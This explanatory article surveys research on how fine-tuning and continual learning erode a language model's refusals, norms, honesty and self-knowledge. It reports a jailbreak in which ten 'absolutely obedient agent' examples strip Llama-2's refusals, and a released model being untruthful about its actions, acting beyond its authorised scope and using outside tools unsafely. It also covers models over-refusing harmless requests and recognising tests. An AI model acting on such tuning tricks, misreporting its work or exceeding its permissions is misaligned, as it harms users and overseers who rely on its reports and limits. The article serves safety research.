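# Which Learned Content a Language Model Must Keep to Stay Safe: Refusal, Norms, Honesty and Self-Knowledge

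## What further training can take away from a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text using its weights, billions of numbers that it combines with the text so far to score every possible next word or word fragment. Developers set the weights through training. They run text through the model, compare its predictions with the word that actually came next, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The same set of weights stores French grammar, the boiling point of ethanol and the habit of refusing certain requests, with no separate set for safety.

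In pretraining, the longest stage, a model learns language and most of its facts from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a bomb-making tutorial as readily as a cake recipe. Developers therefore add safety training, in which they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and reward the kinds of response they want. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A law firm might also fine-tune a model, using different data, to draft contracts in its house style.

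Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W has about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and the model then uses W + BA instead of W. B and A have 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as W. The model's behaviour depends on the sum, so a LoRA update can change its conduct too, even though W stays the same.

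Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks while trying to keep what it learned earlier. The field's long-standing problem is catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of old abilities as a network learns new ones, which psychologists and computer scientists have described since the late 1980s. It usually happens because ordinary fine-tuning measures error only on the new data. If a change to the weights improves the model's work on contracts but ruins its French, the measured error still falls. Retention methods are changes to training that are meant to preserve earlier content, such as mixing in old examples, by making the loss of old abilities count as error too.

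### Four kinds of content that bear on safety

A model can forget many things without becoming less safe. A model that drafts contracts, for example, doesn't need to name the moons of Jupiter. The content that matters here is alignment-critical knowledge, which is learned content whose loss would make a model's conduct less safe even if it kept everything else. The four main candidates are refusal, norms, honesty and self-knowledge.

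Refusal is the tendency to decline harmful requests, such as one for a chemical weapon recipe. Norm knowledge is the ability to tell right from wrong conduct and to know the rules the model should follow. A model with this knowledge can recognise that threatening to expose a colleague's affair unless he signs a budget is blackmail, and wrong. Honesty means saying what the model's internal information supports, including "I don't know" when someone asks for the attendance at a village football match in 1962. Self-knowledge is accurate information about what the model is and how it behaves, such as the fact that it is an AI system. Oversight awareness is information that the present conversation is a test or that someone is monitoring it.

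Refusal is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way, while norm knowledge and self-knowledge are information that a model holds, whether or not it acts on it. Honesty needs some of each, because a model must have information about where its knowledge runs out and be inclined to report it. (The phrase "alignment-critical knowledge" stretches the word "knowledge" to cover dispositions too.) A model can have the information without the disposition. For example, it could label blackmail as wrong in an ethics quiz and then write a blackmail letter when a user asks for one, so a good quiz score is weak evidence that the model would refuse the request.

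### Erased, or still there and unused

If a model refused weapon requests before an update and complies afterwards, the update may have destroyed whatever the refusals depended on, or all of it may still be in the weights but the model no longer uses it. Testing the model once before and once after the update can't distinguish these cases. They need different repairs, because content that is merely unused should be recoverable with very little work.

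In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose that performance on a task depends on both the underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply that knowledge to the task. (This is unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of safety.) They call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the model loses task alignment but keeps the knowledge.

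To separate the two, they needed a model whose every fact they controlled, so they invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a small model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on a new task, answering questions about 20,000 people absent from its earlier training. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 of the new task's 62,500 training steps, each step being one update to the weights.

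It would be odd for 150 small adjustments to wipe out facts about 100,000 people, and the recovery test suggests that they did not. At each stage of training, the researchers gave the model a short refresher on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The refresher contained none of the answers in the test half, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored near zero. The scores stayed close to 100% throughout the collapse and were still 96% at the end of the new task. The recovery test was also stricter than the score that collapsed, since it required the whole answer to be exactly right, while the other score checked only the first fragment. Zheng and colleagues also found that the first 150 steps moved the weights in much the same space as the earlier question-answering training had. They interpret this to mean that the new task first undid the old habit of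 answering and then taught its own.

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten handwritten examples made Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. The examples had a harmful purpose but no explicitly toxic content. They trained the model to introduce itself as an "absolutely obedient agent" and then do something innocent, such as telling a joke about cats.

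Zheng and colleagues repeated this on LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, a model with extensive safety training. They measured attack success rate as the share of harmful test requests the model did not refuse, which they call the jailbreak rate. This slightly overstates the attack's success, because a rambling non-answer also counts. According to the appendix to *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, the rate rose from 0% to 99.80% after ten passes over the ten examples, which took only ten training steps at their batch size. The researchers then trained the damaged model for ten passes on the original model's refusals to ten harmful questions from outside the test set, and the rate fell to 0.77%.

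Ten refusals are very few examples for learning from scratch which of several hundred unfamiliar requests to decline. This suggests that the model still had the knowledge it needed and had stopped acting on it. But the ten refusals may instead have taught the model to decline nearly everything, and the jailbreak rate can't rule that out. One of the ten questions was how to evict a tenant legally, and the refusal in the repair data treated it as a question about illegal eviction. The jailbreak rate should therefore be reported with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test requests that a model declines, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect jailbreak rate of zero but is useless.

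The two experiments' results also differ in how much data it took to damage the model. In the invented-people setting, adding only 20 or 200 new people at a time caused little forgetting, and forgetting increased with the number of people. In the safety setting, ten examples were enough. The models and training settings differ, so the comparison is limited, but it suggests that a small dataset does not guarantee a small effect on safety. What the examples teach probably matters more than how many there are, and the ten obedience examples teach almost the opposite of refusal.

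### How content becomes hidden

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers a mechanism by which training on new facts could hide old ones without destroying them. The experiments also used invented biographies. In some runs, recall of a set of old facts fell sharply, then partly recovered as training on new facts continued, although the old facts never reappeared in the data. Recall then declined again, slowly and permanently.

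Their explanation begins with a stripped-down memory in which each fact links a key (the question) to a value (the answer). Every key is a mixture of something common to all questions and something peculiar to its own:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

Here μ is the shared part, e is the individual part, and α sets how much the keys have in common. If the answers to all the new questions lie in one region of the vocabulary, the quickest way to reduce the error is to push every output towards that region. Because old questions resemble new ones, their outputs move too, at a speed of roughly α times the average error on the new facts. Old answers outside the region then rank below answers inside it. But their positions relative to each other, which hold the information about individual facts, hardly change.

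The recovery comes from normalisation, a standard component of these networks that rescales internal signals to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shift common to all facts shrinks the parts specific to each one. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shrinking interferes with them too, so training removes the shift and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in a model with the same general design as today's language models, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

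So erasure and disuse are better thought of as two processes that can happen in the same model at once. Disuse sets in quickly and can be reversed, while erasure is slow and permanent. The experiments tested factual recall, and it is a guess that refusal works the same way. The collapse of LLaMa-2-7B-Chat after ten training steps, when it began answering almost every request in the same obedient manner, does at least look more like a single shift affecting all its answers than the loss of thousands of separate lessons.

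Besides retraining, researchers can look for hidden content with a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether information (say, "this request is harmful") can be read from a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

### How much ordinary training removes

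Experiments on forgetting often use training setups that nobody would choose for a product. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) instead studied released models in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of further training, on about 100 sets of questions. They list ten earlier papers for contrast and class seven of them as reporting high forgetting. Their own results mostly show low to moderate forgetting, where "low" means under 10% of questions and "high" means over 20%.

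The way they counted matters. Average accuracy can stay flat while a model loses some answers and gains others, so Harmon and colleagues followed each question separately and counted those that went from right to wrong. They then corrected for luck. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will appear to show 25% forgetting, because a quarter of the time the first guesses right and the second guesses wrong. For questions with k options the correction subtracts

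(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

which is the share of right-to-wrong changes one would expect from guessing alone.

Their questions did include a group on safety and truthfulness. It combines four sections of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam (moral scenarios, moral disputes, jurisprudence and business ethics), with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which draws on common human misconceptions, and part of the safety benchmark SaladBench. They used this group only where both models in a pair had already learned to follow instructions, because models that haven't need worked examples in the prompt, which would bias the behaviour under test.

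| Further training | Models | Forgotten, all questions | Forgotten, safety and truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen 2.5 Instruct, four sizes | 6.7–8.5% | no test |
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen 2.5 Coder, four sizes | 6.4–8.0% | no test |
| Reasoning, small datasets | s1.1 and LIMO | 2.6–7.7% | 2.8–7.5% |
| Reasoning, large datasets | OpenThinker, three versions | 2.9–12.6% | 3.3–8.7% |
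| Reasoning about code, large datasets | Nemotron Code Reasoning, two sizes | 14.9–17.7% | 12.3–14.2% |
| Mathematics, large dataset | OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8% | 19.5% |

The reassuring overall finding holds best for small datasets and broad mixtures of data. It does not hold for the model in the last row. Before its mathematics training, that model knew the answers to about 36% of the safety and truthfulness questions, after correcting for guessing. It then lost 19.5% of the questions, more than half of those it had known. The third version of OpenThinker lost 8.7% of the questions in this group but gained 7.5%, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have seen almost no change.

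As Harmon and colleagues point out, these figures do not distinguish erased content from content the model still has but does not use. Some of the measured loss came from the format of the answers. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the right answer inside a program, and giving them a few worked examples in the prompt removed much of the apparent forgetting. This fits what Zheng and colleagues found and may explain part of the gap between this study and the earlier literature, though the breadth of the training data also seems to explain a good deal of it.

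The study's multiple-choice questions give some evidence about norm knowledge and a little about truthfulness. None of its benchmarks tests whether the model declines open-ended harmful requests, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, or what it knows about itself. A model could therefore show low forgetting on this scale and still suffer the kind of collapse in refusal that LLaMa-2-7B-Chat showed after training on ten examples.

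## How to decide whether something learned is alignment-critical

Researchers who want to keep a model safe through further training first have to decide what "safe" covers, and they don't agree on this. Their definition determines which examples they store and which tests they run on the updated model. Content outside the definition gets no deliberate protection, and its loss can easily go unnoticed.

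### Three definitions in use

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) define a safety-aligned model as one that "consistently respects ethical and policy-based constraints". They then narrow this in stages, first to complying with safe prompts and refusing harmful ones. To check this, they collect prompts that are unsafe or need careful handling, pair each with the response they want, and count the model as safe if its output is safe for every pair. The method that worked best in their experiments replays stored examples during fine-tuning, and each of these is an unsafe prompt with a refusal.

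The phrase "ethical constraints" would normally include keeping a confidence or admitting a mistake, but the researchers' store of examples contains neither. If fine-tuning ruined both habits and left refusal intact, the attack success rate would not change.

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, define the critical thing as a set of weights. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, restrains LoRA updates in "alignment-critical" parameters, meaning "those whose perturbation disproportionately alters a model's refusal response". This builds refusal into the definition itself. To find the parameters they use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply a model's error reacts when the weights move in each direction:

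F = E[∇L ∇Lᵀ]

Here L is the error (the "loss") and ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest. In the paper's description, L is the error on the new task, not on a safety task such as refusing harmful requests. The method therefore picks out the directions that matter most to the new task. The researchers call these directions alignment-critical because changes along them also damaged refusals on DriftCheck, their set of 10,000 one-line prompts. Half of the prompts are harmless, such as asking which planet is called the Red Planet, and half are harmful, such as asking for a phishing script.

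That check ties the chosen directions to refusal. But the matrix would still give a low rank to a direction that mattered greatly to refusal and hardly at all to the new task. A direction that honesty depends on could also go unprotected, because single-line harmful requests wouldn't reveal the damage.

The widest of the three definitions comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*. They treat alignment as a series of preferences that a model learns one after another, and their opening diagram names harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness. Each preference takes the form of prompts with a better and a worse answer. One prompt asks which disease you can cure just by touching someone. The better answer doubts that touch can cure any disease, and the worse one promises a cure for lepers. After each stage of training, the model should still favour the better answers from all the stages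 so far, which means maximising the sum over stages of

E[log σ(r(better) − r(worse))]

where r is a score derived from the probability the model gives an answer, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

This definition covers honesty, but only as a fixed list of good answers. The leprosy pair teaches a true answer to one question, but whether "I don't know" is honest depends on what the particular model has learned, which may change with every update. The formula also gives a lost preference for short answers the same weight as a lost preference against helping poisoners. None of the three definitions covers the model's self-knowledge.

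### Five questions to ask

Defining alignment-critical knowledge by the effect of losing it avoids favouring refusal from the start, but the definition covers more than a developer can guard equally well. The following five questions are proposed for setting priorities, though nobody has yet checked them against real updates.

1. If the model lost this content and nothing else, would unsafe conduct increase?
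2. Could other content, or a safeguard outside the model, do the same job?
3. How cheaply could the developer restore it?
4. Would routine tests show the loss?
5. Is more of it always safer?

If unsafe conduct would not increase, the content isn't alignment-critical and the other questions don't arise. If it would, then replacement, repair and detection together determine how much damage a loss can do before someone puts it right. A rough estimate is

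failures = n × h × (1 − c) × d

where n is the number of conversations a day, h is the extra share that go dangerously wrong, c is the share of those that other safeguards catch, and d is the number of days until the developer has noticed and repaired the loss.

Suppose an assistant holds 10,000 conversations a day, and that losing either refusal or honesty would make one in a thousand go wrong, or ten a day. If a filter catches 90% of the refusal failures and a daily test exposes the problem after one day, one failure gets through. If nothing catches the dishonest answers and they continue for 30 days, 300 get through. These numbers are invented, but differences this large in the share of failures caught and in how long the problem lasts are quite plausible. A developer who considered only how bad each loss would be on its first day would miss them.

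Asking whether more of the content is always safer also helps set the target level. If more isn't always safer, a method that maximizes the content can make the model worse.

### A medical assistant with new guidelines

Li and colleagues name medicine as a specialised field to which developers might adapt a general assistant. For example, a hospital might take a model with ordinary safety training and fine-tune it on several thousand questions and answers drawn from revised treatment guidelines. Doctors, nurses and patients would use it.

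An update should remove some of what the model knew. If new guidelines halve the dose of a drug, remembering the old dose is dangerous. This makes it hard to test the update by comparing answers before and after, because many of them should differ. Stephanie Chan's keynote at a continual-learning conference, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), suggested metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks that a relation between answers holds, without needing to know the correct answer. Chan's example is a self-driving car that should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. The laws may be different in 2030, but that relation should still hold. Likewise, the hospital's assistant may give a new dose after the update, but it should give the same dose to a polite nurse and a hurried one.

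The assistant should keep content of all four kinds. It should refuse a visitor who asks which overdose would look like a natural death. It should recognise that an employer has no right to an employee's diagnosis. When the guidelines don't cover a drug in pregnancy, it should say so. It should also know that it can't see a patient's chart unless someone pastes it in. Losing any of these would make the assistant less safe, unlike losing the ability to write sonnets.

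Medical facts are harder to classify. If the model forgets that two drugs are dangerous together, someone could die, so that fact seems alignment-critical. But if the model is still honest, it can tell a nurse that it isn't sure and suggest asking a pharmacist. Honesty can partly make up for a very large number of missing facts, and it is still needed however many facts the model keeps, because some questions will always fall outside them.

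The hospital has other substitutes outside the model. A filter can block requests about poisoning people, access controls can keep the employee's diagnosis from the model, and an instruction at the start of every conversation can state that the assistant has no access to charts. The obvious safeguard against false confidence is a human check, but a pharmacist without time to check every answer will tend to check the ones the assistant marks as doubtful.

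The effort needed for repair varies in much the same way. A handful of example refusals may be enough to restore refusal, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Restoring a fact about charts may take one sentence. Restoring the model's honesty about the limits of its knowledge takes more work, because "I don't know" is the right training answer only for questions that the updated model would get wrong, and the hospital has to find those questions.

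It would also have to notice the problem first. A hospital would probably test the assistant on the new guidelines and perhaps on a list of harmful requests. Every question in a guidelines exam has an answer in the guidelines, so an assistant that has stopped admitting ignorance could still get full marks. Large developers test more widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a flagship model, covers hallucinations, obeying restrictions and deceptive interactions with users as well as harmful requests. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often creates a fixed test after identifying a failure, so there may well be no test for a kind of loss that nobody has run into yet.

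More refusal is not always safer. If a parent asks what dose is toxic because their child has swallowed some tablets, a refusal wastes time. Strict confidentiality can also do harm, for example if the assistant withholds a patient's allergy from an emergency doctor. More honesty comes closest to always being safer, as long as honesty includes giving an answer when the model has one. More oversight awareness may not be safer, since an assistant that recognises test questions might be careful only with those.

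For this hospital, the model's honesty about the limits of its knowledge deserves most of the training effort. Refusal needs a filter and a before-and-after test that includes requests from worried parents as well as poisoners. A different deployment could reverse these priorities, and much of the disagreement about them comes from people having different deployments in mind.

### Refusal first

Alssum and colleagues consider a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. Customers upload their own data, which may include harmful examples, and the company is responsible for whatever the resulting model produces. People can misuse the model from the day it is released. The company can also measure that risk the same day by testing the model on a list of harmful requests and calculating the attack success rate, but no one has a similarly convenient measure of good values.

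The estimate of failures above counts every failure equally, which seems wrong, because one usable recipe for a biological weapon could do more harm than thousands of wrong medication doses. For a model with dangerous expertise, that difference may be enough to make refusal alignment-critical.

A model's tendency to refuse may also weaken without any attack. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) presents a thought experiment in which a coding assistant called CodeBot keeps learning from its users. When it refuses a request, users sometimes object that they are security professionals who need the code for a test, and they are usually telling the truth. Through ordinary learning from feedback, CodeBot gradually learns that users who push back tend to be legitimate, and it refuses less and less.

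On the other hand, developers already have several tools for refusal, including filters and quick retraining. Refusal also doesn't prevent harm that arises during a task the model was right to accept.

### Honesty first

The argument for putting honesty first is that people oversee a model partly through what it tells them, so a loss of honesty can hide other losses. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) reports that it ran the tests when it didn't, its user is less likely to discover anything else it did wrong. A loss of refusal is easier to notice because the harmful answer is visible in the output.

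OpenAI faced a case of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The reason was that the model fell short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had got worse on deception and "scope authorization". The newspaper's article, republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, says that the model wasn't always truthful about which actions it had taken. It would also continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

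Both faults concern how a model carries out work it has accepted, so a test made of harmful requests could easily miss them. A developer using either refusal-based definition would have had no particular reason to look for them. OpenAI checked for them and held back a more capable model because of what it found.

The decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would have shelved the model for deception alone, because the faults appeared together. A regression between versions also doesn't prove that the model forgot anything. Training that rewards finishing tasks could have taught it to push past obstacles and gloss over them afterwards. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. More caution isn't always better, because an agent that asks permission at every step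 stays within scope but gets little done.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, on 17 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its system card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi). A single overall alignment score would not have shown most of the changes from GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to trick into harmful answers, which led OpenAI to adjust what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests.

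There are two good replies to the argument for honesty. First, overseers can check what a model did by reading the logs of its actions instead of relying on its own report. Someone evidently caught GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports without the model admitting to them, though logs help less as tasks grow longer and people read only the summary. Second, an honest model can still be dangerous, because it could truthfully explain how to make a nerve agent and be open about what it was unsure of.

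### Values first

No list of refusals or reporting rules covers every situation. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post from a LessWrong series on continual learning, points out that capable agents will have to act in areas where people have not worked out what they want. Agents won't have precise instructions there, so they will need some understanding of the goals people would endorse. On this view, a developer should first protect the model's knowledge of norms and its inclination to act on them, because the model can use that knowledge to work out what to refuse and report.

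Chan's keynote uses the philosopher W. V. Quine's description of a person's beliefs as a web to suggest how a model might hold such values. Beliefs at the edge of the web, such as "the shop shuts at six", change easily with experience. Beliefs near the centre, such as the rules of logic, are the last to change because so many others depend on them. Chan places fundamental values near the centre too, and suggests that neural networks may already learn in roughly this way, with inner "beliefs" that are harder to change. She asks whether existing retention methods could preserve these core beliefs, or whether a model could keep them in a separate module that training doesn't change.

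LLaMa-2-7B-Chat lost its refusals easily, which suggests that safety training doesn't automatically make what it teaches central to the model. According to Chan's slides, Jack Morris turned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a model that had only been pretrained, by training it on a small collection of web text.

Chan also asks whether anyone can make sure that the inner beliefs are the right ones. This is the main difficulty with putting values first. A belief may be hard to change because many other beliefs depend on it, which doesn't make it good, and a method that locks in a model's core values will also lock in any mistakes among them. Values are also the hardest of the candidates to measure, because quiz scores are a poor guide to conduct, so a developer who protects values first will find it hard to tell whether the protection worked.

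### Goals that change after release

All three positions assume that the danger is losing something good. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes ways a model that keeps learning after release could acquire new goals, whether or not it loses the old content.

The simplest is that the model learns them from its job. Developers can choose their training data with safety in mind, but a deployed model learns from whatever work it does. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. It also cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

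Reflection can also change how a model behaves. An agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the others. It would still have all three aims, and separate tests would detect each one, but it could behave quite differently. If many copies of the model share a memory, one copy's conclusion could spread to the rest.

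Retention methods do little against a change of ranking, because they try to preserve old content and a change of ranking leaves all of it in place. The post suggests a little "character training", which reinforces the traits a developer wants, each day before the updated model is redeployed. It also favours updates that people can read, such as notes in a text file, and limits on how far a model can drift from the version its developers tested.

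The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reaches a similar list by considering regulation. A safety evaluation describes the model that the evaluators tested, so it goes out of date as the model learns. The Initiative proposes, among other things, building models with a stable part for safety behaviour and a "plastic" part that learns from users. Whoever builds such a model would have to decide what belongs in the stable part. If that part held only refusals, both of the faults reported in GPT-6.1 Astra could still have developed.

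The Initiative itself says that the most advanced models do not yet learn this way at scale. Developers still mostly release separate versions, which they can test one at a time. Once a model learns continuously, testing it more often will help less than developers might hope, because the model can also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer.

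## Refusal: what the habit consists of and why further training weakens it

When a chat model declines to write a phishing email, it distinguishes the request from a harmless one, such as a request for a newsletter, and responds with a refusal instead of an email. Further training can damage either step.

The two steps seem to be partly separate inside the network. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one pattern of activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some prompts that suppress the refusal leave the harmfulness pattern in place, so the model complies with a request that it still represents as harmful. Refusal also seems to draw on little of what a model knows about right and wrong, so the first step may not require much ethical knowledge.

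### One direction or several

At each point in a text, a model's activations form a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is one way for the numbers to change together. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. In all 13 open chat models they tested, with up to 72 billion weights, a single direction largely governed refusal. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body.

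This suggested one reason why refusal is fragile. If a behaviour depends heavily on one direction, a small change to the weights could weaken it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reproduced the single-direction result on four models. It also found that fine-tuning on a few examples had changed the weights 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one. Most of the change could still be in other directions, however.

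Later papers report more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in every model it tested, and any direction inside such a region controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. To explain this, the paper proposes that all the kinds share a core, and that each also has specific parts that shape the style of the refusal.

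So a single direction is useful for studying refusal but doesn't fully describe it. Researchers can still use it to track how a model changes during an update. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless prompts remain, how far the direction has rotated from its original position, and how much refusal still depends on it. Researchers who track only one direction might not notice if a model loses one category of refusal.

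### Learning one sentence for every harmful request

Another explanation for the fragility starts from the fact that refusals tend to be nearly identical. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared how the responses began. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of responses to harmless instructions and over 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

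If a model learns to refuse by learning a stock sentence, learning a refusal should look like learning any other stock sentence. To test this, researchers trained a model on harmful instructions with three kinds of answer: a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, and a safe response written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and also produced them for harmful instructions it had not seen in training. The specific responses scored much lower, but the comparison is uneven because the score measured overlap in wording, and a specific response can be worded in many acceptable ways.

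They also used the norm of the gradient to measure how strongly training on each kind of answer would change the weights. The gradient lists how quickly the error changes as each weight changes, and its norm is its overall length. A large norm means that a training step changes the weights a lot, usually because the model's current output is far from the target answer. All the measurements started from the same Llama-3-8B model and used the same four harmful prompts.

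| Training answer | Gradient norm | Cosine with fixed refusal | Error (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 58.56 | 1.00 | 6.74 |
| Arbitrary string, always the same | 54.37 | 0.30 | 7.09 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 26.22 | 0.23 | 4.30 |
| Natural response to the request | 7.34 | −0.05 | 1.23 |

The fixed refusal pulled about eight times as hard as the natural response and about as hard as the arbitrary string. This is because the model could already nearly produce the natural response, while the fixed refusal was as unfamiliar to it as a random sentence. If the errors are the usual average over word fragments, the fixed refusal's error of 6.74 means that the model gave a typical fragment of it a probability of e^−6.74, or about 1 in 850, compared with about 1 in 3 for the natural response. Repeating one explanation for every request gave intermediate values, so adding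 an explanation isn't enough to make a refusal natural.

Zhang and colleagues call such a refusal an "outlier mode", an answer that is improbable for the original model and barely depends on the request. They think a model can learn such an answer quickly but also lose it quickly, because little of its other language supports it. The gradients are consistent with this but don't prove it, because they cover only four prompts and only the output head, the last part of the network, which turns activations into word scores. A gradient taken before the model has learned an answer also doesn't directly measure how long the answer will last.

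### What natural responses save

NEST (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets), developed to test how long refusals last, replaces the stock sentence with a response that explains why the particular request is harmful and offers an acceptable alternative. Asked how to read a partner's private messages, for example, a model trained this way might explain why that violates the partner's privacy and suggest a conversation instead.

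The study trained each of three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, varying only the answers to the harmful ones. It then trained the models on 10,000 more harmless instructions, as a customer might, and tested them on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Another model scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

Qwen2.5-7B learned safety from a dataset called Do-Not-Answer. After the continued training, 74.83% of its responses were harmful if it had learned fixed refusals, compared with 58.73% if it had learned natural responses. Natural responses helped substantially, but all three models trained on them still responded harmfully to most prompts.

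| Model | Answers in safety training | Harmful before continued training | Harmful after | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| | Chat model's usual answers | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 |
| | NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| | Chat model's usual answers | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 |
| | NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
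| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
| | Chat model's usual answers | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 |
| | NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

The last column only partly supports the claim that natural responses last longer. The Qwen model trained with NEST finished safer than the one trained on fixed refusals because it started much safer, but it lost slightly more. On Mistral the losses were close. NEST clearly reduced both the loss and the final rate only on Llama. It had a similar advantage on Llama after further training on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST.

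A good score right after safety training is weak evidence that a model will stay safe through further training, so a developer who tests only before release can miss the problem. In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained models on pairs of better and worse responses instead of single answers. A Mistral chat model's rate of harmful responses was then 0.06% with the standard pairs and 0.19% with pairs chosen by NEST. After continued training, the rates rose to 75.40% and 71.28%.

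The researchers suggest perplexity as a cheap warning sign. It measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of word fragments and pᵢ is the probability that the original model gives to fragment i. Higher perplexity went with greater loss of safety within each model's experiments (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but the correlation fell to 0.28 across all the results combined. Below a perplexity of about 3, more naturalness brought little benefit. The experiments also don't separate the effect of naturalness from those of length, variety and attention to the request, and NEST's answers differ from stock refusals in all of these.

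A rival account holds that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a response, so anything that disturbs those words also disturbs the refusal. Zhang and colleagues tried versions in which the safe answer came later in the response. Several of these lost less safety during continued training, but mainly because they were more harmful to begin with, and none finished with a lower rate of harmful responses than plain NEST.

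A possible drawback of longer refusals is that explaining the harm can reveal some of the harmful detail. On Llama, before the continued training, NEST gave the fewest responses with at least moderately specific harmful content (20.8%, against 23.5% for fixed refusals). At a stricter threshold for detail, it did slightly worse (5.2% against 4.0%).

### The order of training

Safety training usually comes before a customer's fine-tuning, and this seems to be the worse order for safety. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights on a safety task and a capability task, in each order. They tested all nine pairings of three safety tasks with three capability tasks, and cut every dataset to 2,261 examples so that differences in size couldn't explain the results.

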